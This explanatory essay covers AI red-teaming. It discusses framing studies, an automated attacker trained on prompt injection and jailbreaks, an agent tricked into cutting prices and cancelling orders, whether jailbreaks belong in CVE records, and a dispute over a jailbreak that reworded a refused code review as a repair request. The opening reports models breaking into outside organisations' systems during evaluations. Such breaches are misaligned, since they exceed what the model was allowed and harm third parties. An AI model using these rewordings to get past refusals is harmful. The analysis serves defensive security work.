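In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. Refusal red-teaming would probably not have predicted these break-ins, because nobody was trying to get a forbidden answer and the models went beyond the tests they were given.

Red-teamers usually look for what they are asked to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the request matters. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways the instructions and set-ups differed. For example, some red-teamers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while others were given a single risk and a list of its subcategories.

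The team then ran a simulation. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy). For each kind, the model wrote a broad version, a narrower one and one that named a specific danger, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model, using the same method, produced 100 attacks from each set, and the team ran all 4,500 against five open-weight models. Another model graded the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

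| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / narrower / specific danger | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The last row doesn't show the differences between kinds of harm. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. Naming a specific danger helped the attacker only for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and the two more specific versions about 5%. Developers guard the most notorious dangers most heavily, so a team told to test only those could conclude that such a model is safer than it is.

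Feffer and colleagues estimate that switching to another kind of harm typically changes the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to another target model by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%, so what testers ask for matters almost as much as which model they test. But the full statistical model, which includes the instructions, the kind of harm and the target, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in results.

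The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than 20,812 replies might suggest, because the team didn't test otherwise identical instructions with and without them. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain the results. The evidence on specificity is better because the team varied it deliberately. The main patterns were the same in a repeat with an unnamed frontier model, first as attacker and then as target.

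The original instructions were for people, but no people took part as attackers, and a single model did all the grading. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many separate weaknesses a team would find. An attacker could raise its success rate by reusing one weakness.

All 45 sets of instructions asked for harmful content, so the experiment didn't compare refusal testing with system testing. But the researchers concluded that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms testers weren't asked to look for, and this also applies to the choice between testing refusals and testing the system. A contractor hired to make a chatbot produce forbidden text has no reason to examine its email permissions. If the customer reads in the final report that the assistant passed red-teaming, but the report omits the instructions, the customer may assume that someone checked both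 its refusals and its permissions.

### Do prompt injection and jailbreaks share a cause?

In both prompt injection and jailbreaking, someone writes text that gets a model to do what its developer didn't want. If the two had the same cause, training against one might also protect against the other, and it would matter less which one testers worked on.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker on both. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker model trains against several defender models that are also learning, so it has to find new attacks as they improve. The whole process used roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by reward, on one of its recent production models.

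Prompt injection and jailbreak exercises use different rewards. In a prompt injection exercise, the attacker can alter some low-authority material, such as a web page the defender reads. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the original task. In a jailbreak exercise, a grader compares the defender's answer with the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to make the defender's answer more like the harmful one, and the defender tries to make it less like it by refusing or giving safe help.

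OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. In a rerun of a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the attacks that human competitors wrote, once the researchers corrected one grading mistake. It resisted 95.9% of a particularly hard group of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Its resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, on some other attacks and situations that OpenAI kept out of the training.

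There are no comparable results for jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues report GPT-5.6's robustness only for prompt injection, and they say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. The paper shows that one training method can handle both problems, but not that progress on one carries over to the other. OpenAI could test whether it does by training one copy of a model only against injections and another only against jailbreaks, then testing each on both.

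One comparison suggests that training a model against injection does little to help it resist jailbreaks. In the later OpenAI tests described above, GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to refuse jailbreak attempts, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 heavily against injection. This is weak evidence, because the prompts in those tests were aimed at earlier GPT models.

There is also a reason to expect a difference. To resist an injection, a model has to work out whose instructions to follow. A jailbreaker is usually the user, whose instructions the model should normally follow, so the model has to judge the request itself. Until someone runs the experiment, testers shouldn't assume that a model that resists one kind of attack will resist the other.

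OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An ordinary program that checked who was allowed to change prices could have stopped the price cut even if the model had been fooled. OpenAI's robustness figures for GPT-5.6 leave out such protections outside the model, so real attackers should succeed less often than the figures imply.

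### Three deployments, three orders of work

What to test first depends on what an attacker could gain, who can reach the system and what the tester's organisation can change. These factors differ widely between an AI developer, a hospital and a hosting company.

| Deployment | What is at stake | Likely attackers | What the organisation can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab's public model | Dangerous capabilities, the model's weights, customers' data | Anyone with an account or a stolen key, including state groups | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, access rules, security of the weights |
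| A hospital assistant that reads patient files | Patients' records, and the accuracy of what staff read | Data thieves, outsiders whose letters reach the assistant, staff who look up people they shouldn't | Permissions, tools, software updates, logs |
| A company that hosts open-weight models | Customers' prompts and keys, computing power | Paying customers, key thieves, outsiders looking for unpatched servers | Serving software, separation between customers, key handling, an added classifier |

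The lab should start by testing refusals and classifiers in the areas where its model can do harm that freely available models can't. An attacker needs only an account to try to bypass them, and only the lab can retrain the model. The test should also cover monitoring and rapid response, which Anthropic lists among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. A red team could run a mock campaign from several accounts over several days and record what it achieved before anyone shut it down. The lab should also test the security of its servers soon, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its classifiers or monitoring. But far fewer people can attempt that than can open an account, and a frontier lab can afford a separate team to prevent it.

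The hospital should start with permissions. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter. Testers can create two fictitious patients and put a harmless instruction in one patient's letter, then check whether the assistant opens the other patient's file or sends anything outside the hospital. They should also check whether it gives the nurse access to records she couldn't open herself. The hospital can fix all of these problems without changing the model, by limiting each session to one patient and removing tools the assistant doesn't need. It should then turn to the serving software and its updates.

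A jailbreak matters less here. If the nurse gets the assistant to write malware, the hospital will be embarrassed, but no patient's record leaks, and she could have tried the same thing on a public chatbot. Overly strict refusals may be the greater danger. A doctor treating a poisoned patient needs answers about poisons, so testers should include such questions. If patients can use the assistant themselves, then how it responds to someone considering suicide belongs near the top of the testers' list.

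The hosting company should test its serving software first. If that software has a flaw like those in Langflow, outsiders can attack it without an account, and attackers have exploited such flaws within days or even hours of disclosure. The company should next test whether one customer can read another's prompts, and whether anyone would notice a stolen key. It can test the model's refusals last, since a customer who dislikes them can download the same weights and remove the refusals.

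Testing the host's own safeguards becomes more worthwhile as the models get larger. Few people own the hardware to run the biggest open-weight models, so most customers couldn't use them without a host. A classifier and misuse monitoring on the host's servers would therefore keep some people from using these models for harm, and both would be worth attacking in tests once the servers themselves are secure.

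## Whether a jailbreak can be recorded and fixed like a software bug

When the hosting company's testers find a flaw in the serving software, they can add it to the CVE list, where everyone else who runs that software can look it up. The frontier lab's testers will find jailbreaks. Whether jailbreaks belong on the same list depends on the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability and on whether anyone could do something useful with the record.

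### The definition after the semicolon

The CVE Program rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". People who want to keep jailbreaks off the CVE list, including NVIDIA, usually argue from confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are only the first part of the definition.

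The Program doesn't explain how the two parts relate. A strict reader could take the policy wording as a paraphrase of the first part. That is hard to reconcile with another rule, under which CNAs shouldn't count a flaw that has no security impact. The examples of impact in that rule include "another violation of security policy" alongside more access for an attacker and less availability for the target. The more natural reading is that a violation of security policy can be enough, so a jailbreak can qualify without damaging anyone's files.

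A jailbreak still has to violate a security policy, and many of developers' rules are not security policies. The CVE list is for technical cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so a rule against insulting customers surely doesn't count. A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent protects the public but has little to do with computer security. The best candidates are rules about who may use a capability. OpenAI reserves most of Astra's exploit-writing ability for vetted professionals. An unvetted user who reaches it with a jailbreak has gained access that the supplier meant to deny, which is close to the CVE Program's own first example. The same is true of a Fable 5 user who uses a jailbreak to get the capabilities of Mythos 5.

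The Program's treatment of physical attacks supports this reading. Being able to take a device apart normally isn't a vulnerability, but it becomes one if the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against the attack, such as erasing the user's data after several failed logins. A developer who tells the public that its safeguards block dangerous cyber work has arguably made such a claim, so a jailbreak that defeats those safeguards could also count as a vulnerability. The drawback is that a jailbreak is less likely to count if the developer has promised nothing. Including implicit policies helps a little, but a CNA would then have to work out a policy that nobody wrote down.

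### Filters that everyone expects to fail

A different rule makes most jailbreaks hard to record as vulnerabilities. Under the August rules, getting around "inherently imperfect detection" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. This makes sense for antivirus software, which always misses some malware, and it fits safety classifiers just as well. A CNA could decide either way on refusal training, which isn't a separate detector but only works if the model recognises a harmful request.

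The rule gives two examples of exceptions: the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective, or there is a specific vulnerability in the way someone implemented it. PraisonAI, a program for building AI agents, is an example of the second. According to Rapid7, versions before 4.6.78 had a defence against prompt injection that blocked a message only if at least three families of detectors matched it. If one or two matched, the program rated the threat as high but still passed the message to the model. A programmer could find the condition that let the detected attack through, but there is no such condition to find when a classifier scores a disguised request as harmless.

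The other exception would apply if the whole technique were fundamentally ineffective. I doubt that many CNAs would accept that it is, since a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to bypass has some effect, even though UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it reported testing.

The exception used to be more favourable to people who report jailbreaks. Under the 2024 rules, the CVE Program could treat a product's failure to detect a specific pattern as a vulnerability if the developer had explicitly claimed that the product would detect it. A developer who advertised a classifier for malware requests came fairly close to making such a claim. The August revision dropped this example, which probably makes it harder to get a CVE number for a classifier bypass, though both versions offer their exceptions only as examples.

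If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) makes an honest effort and still can't decide whether an issue qualifies, it should assign a CVE number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss what the CVE Program calls a "vulnerability-like" issue. A CNA could defend assigning a number to a jailbreak that opens a restricted capability, but it could also defend refusing to assign one by citing the rule on imperfect detection. The case for numbering an ordinary jailbreak, which opens no restricted capability, is weak.

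### What OpenAI will and won't number

In practice, the developer usually makes the first decision. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and the assignment policy it published in November 2025 excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asks people to report these through separate safety channels. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, distributed software or data, so it uses only the first part of the CVE definition. OpenAI still calls the excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

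A jailbreak of ChatGPT would also run into a second restriction, because OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. If a bug on those servers showed one customer's conversations to another, OpenAI would regard it as a security flaw, but would probably fix it without requesting a CVE number, since users would have nothing to install. The lack of a number for a hosted service is therefore poor evidence that nothing serious went wrong, or that jailbreaks are treated worse than other flaws in hosted services.

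If a CVE Numbering Authority such as OpenAI gives advance notice that it won't assign a CVE number to a flaw, that notice counts as a refusal once the flaw is public. Someone who had published a ChatGPT jailbreak could then ask a supervising body in the CVE Program to decide instead of OpenAI.

The supervising body couldn't reject the request merely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. Notes from a 2024 CVE Program workshop express this principle as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). OpenAI could answer that it excludes jailbreaks because they concern the model's behaviour, not because of the technology. It also has a reasonable argument about server-side flaws. The Program particularly wants a public number if a flaw could do significant harm or if people other than the supplier have to act, and users needn't act when OpenAI makes the repair. But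 a universal jailbreak for exploit-writing could still do significant harm, and OpenAI's policy doesn't deal with that case.

### AI as the finder and AI as the flawed product

CNAs could use official guidance on this, and the CVE Program has been working on it. In December 2024, according to minutes of the CVE Program (2024), a board member urged the Program to set limits on AI assignments before outside organisations shaped them instead. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a draft playbook from its AI working group for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook focuses on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The minutes don't mention jailbreaks, and the board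 was still discussing whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

The CVE Program's July 2026 conference on AI was about AI that finds bugs in ordinary software, and it did not address whether a jailbreak can be recorded and fixed like one of those bugs. The CVE Program (2026) says that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered and that many described a sharp rise in bug reports, in some cases tenfold or more. Flaws in AI products come up only in a short list of survey answers, which mentions prompt attacks, data leakage and immature AI libraries.

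Software bugs found by AI models and jailbreaks of those models are easy to confuse because the same companies are involved in both. If Claude finds a memory error in a video decoder, the record is a normal one that lists the decoder, the affected versions and the fix. How the error was found makes no difference to the person installing the update. For a jailbreak of Claude itself, nobody is sure what to put in those fields.

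The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* shows how different jailbreaks are from software bugs. For an initial six months, the pilot would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to bugs they discover. A participant must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate it, give the most usable information it can about affected versions, and propose a fix where feasible. It must also identify the product by pointing to a repository or a download. A hosted chatbot has neither, so a jailbreak of one fails this requirement regardless of what counts as a security policy.

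At the conference, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that a longer list isn't in itself a sign of trouble. By that reasoning, a jailbreak might deserve a number so that people know they're talking about the same one. But participants said their worst bottleneck was checking reports and weeding out duplicates. They also complained of reports that demonstrated no security impact, and many of them would say the same about a jailbreak report. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers so far that year.

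### Two jailbreaks, eight services and no versions

The CERT Coordination Center, which normally handles software flaws, has published at least one record of jailbreaks, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The record is numbered VU#667211 in the Center's own series and lists no CVE number. Two outsiders each reported one of the jailbreaks. Both were ways of steering a conversation, and each worked on several services with almost the same wording.

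One of the two jailbreaks affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other affected all of these except Meta AI. A comparison with the GitLab prompt injection described earlier shows what is missing.

| What a reader needs | GitLab prompt injection (CVE-2024-3303) | The two jailbreaks (VU#667211) |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | GitLab, three ranges of versions | Names of services, no versions or dates |
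| Reproduction | Details behind a login | A general description, no success rate |
| Cause | CWE-1427 | "A systemic weakness", no CWE number |
| Fix | Three fixed releases | Vendors "have altered services" |
| Action for the reader | Upgrade | None |

The public can't easily reproduce the GitLab flaw either, but an administrator who sees version 17.6.4 knows the flaw is there without having to reproduce it. Someone at the bookkeeping company who read VU#667211 would learn, for example, that Claude was affected, but not which Claude model, or whether the jailbreak worked on a model with the company's own system prompt and classifier.

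According to the note, various vendors gave statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but a reader can't tell who changed what. Of the seven vendors with an entry, only DeepSeek has a statement in it. For Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X, the status is "unknown" and the CERT Coordination Center had received nothing, though some vendors may have replied informally. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is among the affected services.

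The report had apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt, but DeepSeek said the model had made these up. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. The note accordingly lists DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although its main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek and the coordinator seem to have agreed on the facts but disagreed about what "affected" means.

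The Center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services. The note is useful mainly because it shows each vendor that its competitors have the same problem. A vendor that had heard only about its own service might have treated the problem as a local mistake. People outside those companies had nothing to install and no setting to change.

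VU#667211 could have identified affected hosted models by date, since records may use dates as well as versions (for example, "the service as it ran before 10 April"). It could also have listed steps open to a company that builds on somebody else's model, such as tightening its classifier, adding an output check or limiting how many refused requests one account may send. Some of the note's gaps come from the nature of jailbreaks, and others come from vendors who didn't answer.

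### One cause or fifteen

The rules for counting CVEs give strange results for these two jailbreaks. A CNA should assign each affected product a separate number unless it knows that the products share the vulnerable code. Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind eight commercial services, so the first jailbreak would need up to eight numbers and the second up to seven. The total could reach 15, or somewhat fewer if some of the services turn out to run the same model.

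Within a single product, a CNA that isn't sure whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign them one number. Suppose a researcher has a hundred variations on one jailbreak for one model. Retraining might stop all hundred or only sixty, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. The hundred variations would therefore start out under one number, while a single prompt that works on eight chatbots would get eight.

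These rules come from software, where people can look at the code to see whether two bugs are the same. A November 2026 record under CWE-1427 shows how precisely a software flaw can be located. The product is DeepSeek-Reasonix, but the flaw isn't in a DeepSeek model. As CIRCL gives it, the record places the flaw in a function called discoverDocs, in a named file, and identifies the exact code change that repaired it in version 2.53.0. For a jailbreak, the nearest equivalent would be to state which of the model's many billions of weights caused it to comply, and nobody can do that.

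If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't determine a flaw's type or cause when it publishes a CVE record, it has to add that information later, preferably as a Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) number. The CNA might never be able to do this for a jailbreak.

CWE-1427 may be the wrong type for a jailbreak, even though it covers language models and hostile prompts. According to the advice that comes with it, if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause "might be a different weakness", but the advice includes no alternative. CWE-1427 is about how a product builds prompts out of material from outside. In the bookkeeping jailbreak, the software may have built the prompt correctly, with the customer's message clearly marked as hers, and the model still did what she asked.

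There are two other possible CWE entries. If the bookkeeping company had no proper output check, CWE-1426 fits its part in the failure. If the safety classifier missed a disguised request, CWE-1039 might fit. That entry covers automated recognition that copes badly with inputs altered to fool it, and Robust Intelligence (2024) reports that a July 2024 update marked it as an AI-related weakness. Neither entry describes a model that understood a forbidden request and answered it anyway. The choice of entry again depends on which layer one blames, and the parties already disagreed about that.

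The extent of the damage from CWE-1427 also depends on what the application does, according to GCVE's copy of the entry, which lists running unauthorised code and gaining privileges among the consequences. This is another reason to file prompt injections under the application's name. A plain jailbreak produces much the same answer in every application that uses the model with similar safeguards, so there is less reason to file it under any one application's name.

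### How often a jailbreak has to fail

Software bugs can be intermittent too, but an administrator with the right version doesn't have to care how often the old one failed. With a jailbreak the rate is most of the information. The arithmetic is short if one assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. If a jailbreak works with probability *p*, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

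1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A jailbreak that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). If the developer improves its classifier so that 99% of tries fail, the attacker needs about a hundred tries for a similar chance, about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per try | Within 5 tries | Within 20 | Within 100 | Within 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | almost certain | almost certain |
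| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Whether the improvement matters depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try takes a minute, the average wait for a success goes from five minutes to 100, which will slow a determined person but not stop them. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the same improvement cuts the chance of a success from that account from 99% to 18%. An attacker with ten accounts gets 200 tries and an 87% chance of success. The classifier and the account limit protect much better together than either does alone.

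A tester can use the same formula to judge how much to trust a failure to reproduce a jailbreak. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. Putting the rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures. Ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 26%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the table can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Some services return nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, so 300 repetitions are closer to one try than to 300. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the table suggests. A figure such as 99% may also be an average over very different requests. It could mean that each request gets through one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case,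 an attacker with the request that works needs only one try, and repetition doesn't help the others. Anthropic's statement that its updated classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases could describe either situation, as far as an outsider knows.

### What "fixed" can mean

The flaw in vLLM's image handling was fixed in version 0.14.1, which no longer contains the faulty code. Calling a jailbreak "fixed" could mean several things, and vendors often don't say which. At a minimum, it means the reported wording no longer works. A vendor can do this in an afternoon by blocking that text, but a small change to the text may bring the jailbreak back. Vendors "altered services" after VU#667211, but they may have done only this or a good deal more.

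A more useful claim is that the jailbreak and close variants of it now succeed less often than a stated rate. To check this, someone has to write variants that the developer didn't train on, run each a few hundred times and count the successes. The result applies to the model, classifier and settings as they were on the day of the test. A developer who retrains the model has to run the test again, which is why regression tests on old jailbreaks matter.

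The only certain fix for a jailbreak is to remove what it could extract. No prompt can get information out of a model that never learned it and has no tool that could look it up. A developer can also withdraw a service, or route all requests in some area to a weaker model, as Anthropic does for most biology and chemistry. These measures also deprive ordinary users of harmless answers.

None of this automatically disqualifies jailbreaks from the CVE list, which doesn't require a fix. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets a CNA treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. But a record that could only list a jailbreak as less likely to work since a given date would be a new kind of record, and tools that compare version numbers couldn't process it.

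Such a record could still be useful. It would include the model's name or a range of dates, a description of the class of requests that doesn't reveal the jailbreak, and the number of tries that succeeded before and after the change. It should also include any increase in refusals of harmless requests. FLARE-AI's form already has a field for how often a flaw occurs. The bookkeeping company could at least use the record to decide whether to limit repeated attempts or change models.

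Jailbreaks of open-weight models would be the easiest to record like software bugs. The weights come in numbered releases that don't change after publication, and anyone can download one and repeat the test under the same settings. But a record would do the least good here, because someone who wants the forbidden answer can remove the refusals altogether. Hosted models with restricted capabilities are where a good record would matter, but they change without notice and run on machines that outsiders can't inspect.

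### What Vassilev's proof leaves open

Apostol Vassilev proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it. Developers can still fix individual jailbreaks, because different sets of guardrails can have different prompts that defeat them. A developer who learns of one such prompt can add a guardrail against it, though by the same theorem another prompt will defeat the enlarged set. A developer could therefore fix every jailbreak that anyone reports, but could never truthfully say that none remained.

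The claim can't cover every system, because a single guardrail that refuses every request is a finite set that no prompt gets past. So the result has to be about systems that remain useful, meaning that they answer a reasonably wide range of requests. It also builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove if it can express basic arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. Applying this to an AI means treating the AI and its guardrails as something like a formal system, which is quite an idealisation of a program that picks its next word by probability.

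Real services also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a finite blocklist could in principle contain every harmful one. Compiling that list is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. But the length limit does mean that the exact theorem describes an idealised case, and that whether a real system is protected depends on the size of the search.

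Encryption also shows that an attacker can know an attack exists and still know almost nothing about how hard it is to carry out. Trying every possible key would eventually open any message encrypted with a 128-bit key. Banks rely on such encryption anyway because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys and nobody has published a practical shortcut for the best ciphers.

The comparison with cryptography is less reassuring about guardrails than it sounds. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts and can say roughly how much work the best known attack takes. Skilled people keep finding shortcuts around safety classifiers and refusal training within hours, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't indicate whether the next one will take more or less time. That has to be measured separately for each model and kind of request.

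## How serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 dispute and severity scores

How easy a jailbreak is to find doesn't determine how much harm it can do. An easily found jailbreak may give users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Claude Fable 5 gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same work.

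### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government hadn't objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

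The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

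The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying such controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US rules count giving technology to a noncitizen as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic says it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

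Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter didn't mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) noted. Mythos 5 was the less guarded model, but the department could check who would be using it. Anyone could use Fable 5, so the department had to trust its safeguards.

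Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement, which referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other things. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

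### What the Amazon researchers asked for

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, got a copy of Amazon's paper from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she is apparently the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), though Anthropic did choose her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

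By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work because software maintainers need help fixing bugs and checking the fixes. But a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for a way in, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*.

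Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. They may be describing the same script, because programmers often test a patch by running the attack it should stop and checking that it fails. On an unpatched machine, that script would work as an exploit.

Moussouris says the researchers hadn't bypassed the guardrails. That is hard to accept, because Fable 5 had just refused much the same task when it was worded differently. Anthropic's position is easier to defend. Anthropic says the researchers got past a safeguard, but only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. It lists fixing already identified vulnerabilities as a benign use, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk.

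### The same work on weaker models

The weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smallest Claude models, could write the exploit demonstration.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and the tasks may have been easy because, by Moussouris's description, the researchers used code whose flaws they already knew. If a weak model and a strong one both pass an easy test, the result doesn't show how much of the strong model's ability the jailbreak would release on a hard one. Testing that would require making the same request with code on which Mythos 5 succeeds and the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

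About 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. According to Kahn, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5 and several other models could review code similarly. The signatories know what defenders use every day, but Moussouris says they hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their letter doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's tests.

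The best outside evidence on Fable 5's safeguards came after its return, when FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented kinds of jailbreak. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, across five areas including computer security. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

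A broad breach of Fable 5 would therefore probably take more than recombining known techniques. But FAR.AI published its results in late July, so they may be weak evidence about the classifier Anthropic was using in June. They also don't concern narrow jailbreaks like the one Amazon found.

### The government's and Amazon's accounts

If weaker models could do the same work, the government's decision to restrict only Anthropic's two models needs explaining. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official seems to have been worried about what Mythos 5 could do if Fable 5's safeguards failed, and to have taken the jailbreak as a sign that they might. Anthropic was judging what one jailbreak had produced, so it could be right that the output was harmless and still not have answered the official's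 worry.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department. The government doesn't appear to have published the analysis. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong"; if so, it is unclear what problem the evaluation found.

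David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, put more weight on Anthropic's response. He wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In a statement that day, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

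The Executive Brief also relays a more alarming claim from Semafor, whose unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported this suspicion. Even if it's true, the group may have gained nothing it couldn't have got from GPT-5.5.

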